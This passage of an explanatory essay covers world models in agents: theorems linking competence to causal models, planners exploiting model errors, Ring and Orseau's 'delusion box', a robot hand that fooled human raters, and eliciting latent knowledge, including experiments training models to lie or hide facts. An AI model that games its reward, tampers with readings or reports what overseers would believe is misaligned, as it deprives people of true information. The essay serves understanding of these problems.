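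In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) simulated evolution to test the effect of changing goals. Their agents chose among 11 amounts of a resource but perceived each amount only as red or green. Berke and colleagues counted an agent's perception as accurate if it preserved the order of the amounts, so that every amount seen as red was smaller than every amount seen as green, or the reverse. More successful agents had more offspring, which inherited their perception with occasional random changes.

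In simulations by Berke and colleagues, accurate perception became the most common kind after 1,500 generations in only 8% of runs with a single goal, 12% with five goals and 97% with 2,000. The variety of goals mattered more than their number. With two goals that favoured very different amounts of a resource, accurate perception became the most common kind in every run. They give the example of a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose food lives in fresh water. A frog that perceived only whether water was good for its eggs would have trouble finding food.

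This result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If the frog's senses could switch to "good for food" when it was hungry, it could do well without perceiving saltiness. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is inflexible in this way, but they acknowledge that this is controversial. In machines, designers choose whether perception can change with the goal. V-JEPA 2's encoder stayed fixed while the researchers trained the rest of the system, so any later task had to use the same latent states. A robot whose encoder learns from a single reward is closer to the animal with one goal.

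### Coping with change requires a causal model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind are a stronger argument that success requires accurate information about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps making good decisions after its environment changes, an approximate model of what causes what can be recovered from those decisions.

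A small example shows how this can work. Each morning the robot decides whether to sell a carton of milk. Good milk earns €1, spoiled milk costs €3 in compensation, and discarding the carton earns nothing. The milk never spoils if the door stays shut, but if somebody leaves the door open overnight, it spoils with probability p. The engineers tell the robot the probability q that the door was open. Selling is the better choice when

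(1 − qp) − 3qp > 0, which means qp < 1/4.

If the robot always makes the better choice, and it switches from selling to discarding when q passes 1/2, then p must be 1/2. Anyone who observes its decisions can calculate how an open door affects milk, even without finding p in the robot's software.

Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments of the kind they study, an optimal agent's decisions under enough different changes to the environment determine the whole network of causes behind the outcome. If the agent's results fall short of the best possible by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causes.

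The theorem requires an agent that copes with changes to every relevant variable. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as with a diagnosis or a forecast. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds without the second assumption.

One change the agent has to cope with could be a thermometer that starts to read 1.5 °C too low. But the theorem is about agents that are aware of each change. This makes the result more general, because coping with unannounced changes is harder and requires at least as much knowledge. The result doesn't help the robot in the cold store, because nobody has told it about the drift.

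Richens and Everitt also stress that rewarding an agent doesn't guarantee it will learn the causes. If the training data can't distinguish two causal structures, as with the hospital records that fit both a useless drug and a helpful one, no amount of reward will make the agent robust to changes whose effects depend on which structure is correct.

### Reaching distant goals requires a predictive model

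Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider changing goals instead of changing environments. Their agent can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals, and also goals that offer a choice between two such chains. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

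|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, you could have the robot try a door 100 times and choose between two goals, finding it stuck at most k times or finding it stuck more than k times. If the robot changes its choice when k reaches about 30, its decisions contain the information that the door sticks about 30% of the time.

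The formula shows how accuracy depends on competence. If an agent handles chains of 51 sub-goals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most about 10.5 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would require chains of about 5,600 sub-goals. Longer chains can also make up for a high failure rate.

But if the compressor has only a 0.1% chance of failing in any minute, the same agent's estimate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.8%. An agent can therefore be very competent while its model leaves out a rare failure that the manager cares about. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

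The taxi models with bad maps don't contradict the theorem, even though one of them nearly always found the shortest route. The theorem requires some success on every goal, and a few complete failures are enough to void its guarantee. In experiments with small random environments of 20 states, Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. The taxi results show that this doesn't always happen. The taxi models also had single destinations to reach, instead of the long chains and choices in the proof.

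The most important assumption here is that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. The robot in the cold store doesn't, because it only gets readings from a few sensors. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent that observes only part of its environment would have to learn about the rest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such agents.

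Even with an extension, somebody has to specify what counts as success for the agent. An agent that reliably keeps the air below 5 °C must have information about the air, while one that reliably keeps the thermometer's display below 5 needs information about the display, which stops matching the air temperature when the thermometer drifts. Engineers usually measure success with sensors, so they may train an agent to control the display when they want one that controls the air temperature.

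### Plans that exploit the model's errors

While a robot plans inside its world model, it measures success by the model's predictions, not by sensor readings. Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome also tends to select plans whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

Suppose the robot compares 100 plans that would each really save 10 cartons of milk. Its predictions are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cartons. The plan that looks best will then have a predicted saving of about 15 cartons, or almost 18 if the robot compares 10,000 plans. So the model greatly overestimates the plan the robot picks, even though it is unbiased about a plan picked at random, and a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger.

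David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a controller inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. In some runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. When the model's predictions contained very little randomness, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player who moved at random. Adding randomness made the model harder to exploit. At the best setting, the controller survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

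*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots. A learned simulator may be good enough to rank existing controllers but unsafe for training new ones, because training can produce controllers that exploit its errors. Engineers can make the robot avoid plans for which several models predict different outcomes. Trying a plan in the real world can also expose an error that all the models share, if the error affects something the robot's sensors measure.

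### Why an agent might prefer false readings

In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device between an agent and its environment that lets the agent change its readings in any way it likes. They asked which ideal agents would use it. An agent that maximises reward would, because it can set its reward signal to the maximum. So would an agent that tries to reach a goal defined by its readings, and one that tries to predict its readings as well as possible, since the box can make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge has little reason to use the box, because it learns nothing from readings it has chosen itself.

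In the cold store, an ice pack held against the thermometer would be a simple delusion box. If the robot earns a point for every minute the display stays below 5, it may earn more points with the ice pack than by running the compressor and shutting the door. A saboteur could fool the thermometer the same way, but here the robot does it because of how the engineers measure success.

A robot that uses the ice pack need not have any false beliefs. It may have correctly worked out that the ice will keep the display low while the milk gets warm. Better knowledge of the world would then make the robot more likely to cheat. But the robot loses its evidence about the air, because the thermometer's reading no longer depends on the air's temperature.

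Ring and Orseau's agents are mathematical ideals with unlimited computing power, and a real robot that never tried an ice pack might never learn the trick. But a trained system can find a milder version by accident. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

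Bill Hibbard, another computer scientist, proposed in 2012 that an agent's goals should refer to the state of the world as its model describes it, instead of to its sensor readings. A robot whose goal was cold milk would predict that the ice pack leaves the milk warm, so it would have no reason to use it. This works only if the part of the latent state that the engineers label "milk temperature" is about the milk, which raises again the question of whether the model's beliefs are about the air or the display.

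### Reports of what the camera shows

A system might also have the right information and not report it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera. To predict the details of the footage correctly, the system may have to represent both the theft and the picture. But a person watching the footage will think the diamond is safe.

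The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train a "reporter", a part that turns the latent state into answers. They can train it only on cases where they know the right answer themselves. At least two reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator finds the part of the latent state that represents the diamond and reports it.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after looking at the footage and reports that.

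The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, and the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of such cases. This is another identifiability problem, but about the reporter instead of the world. Mislabelled examples make it worse. If the footage fooled the owners in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator would match all 1,000 of their answers and the translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

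Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies and looked for a way each could fail. For example, engineers could prefer the simpler reporter, in the hope that reporting a fact is simpler than simulating a person. But if the system represents the world in concepts very unlike ours, translating them may be more complicated than simulating a person. Giving the owners more cameras helps them catch more thefts, but the reporter could then learn to simulate a better-informed person. None of the remedies worked in every case they could imagine, though a method that fails in the worst case may still work on most real systems.

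Experiments give some reason to hope that researchers can find out what a model knows even when its answers are false. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They could usually still recover the right answer from the models' internal states, using a simple classifier trained only on questions without "Bob". In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it, and several methods could uncover the fact. But in both cases, the researchers had created the gap between what the models knew and what they said, and knew what to look for.

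The altered photographs of animals are closer to the problem with sensors. The image encoders had detected the extra leg, but the models' answers left it out. The models were probably not simulating a human viewer, but the effect for the user is similar. Vo and colleagues could train a classifier to find the leg because they had made the pictures and knew how many legs each animal had, whereas the owners of the vault have no such labels for a theft they haven't noticed.

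Fabien Roger and colleagues built a more direct test in 2023. Their models received a text and several measurements of whether something had happened. In some cases, somebody had tampered with the measurements so that they falsely showed it had. The researchers tried to use the models' internal states to tell these cases from those where it really had happened. Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the four data sets but still made mistakes.

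All of these methods assume that the system has the true information somewhere. To predict what a thermometer with an ice pack on it will show, a model may have to represent the ice. But a model that has learned only from the drifted thermometer may not represent the real temperature, and then even a perfect reporter would give the manager a figure that is too low.
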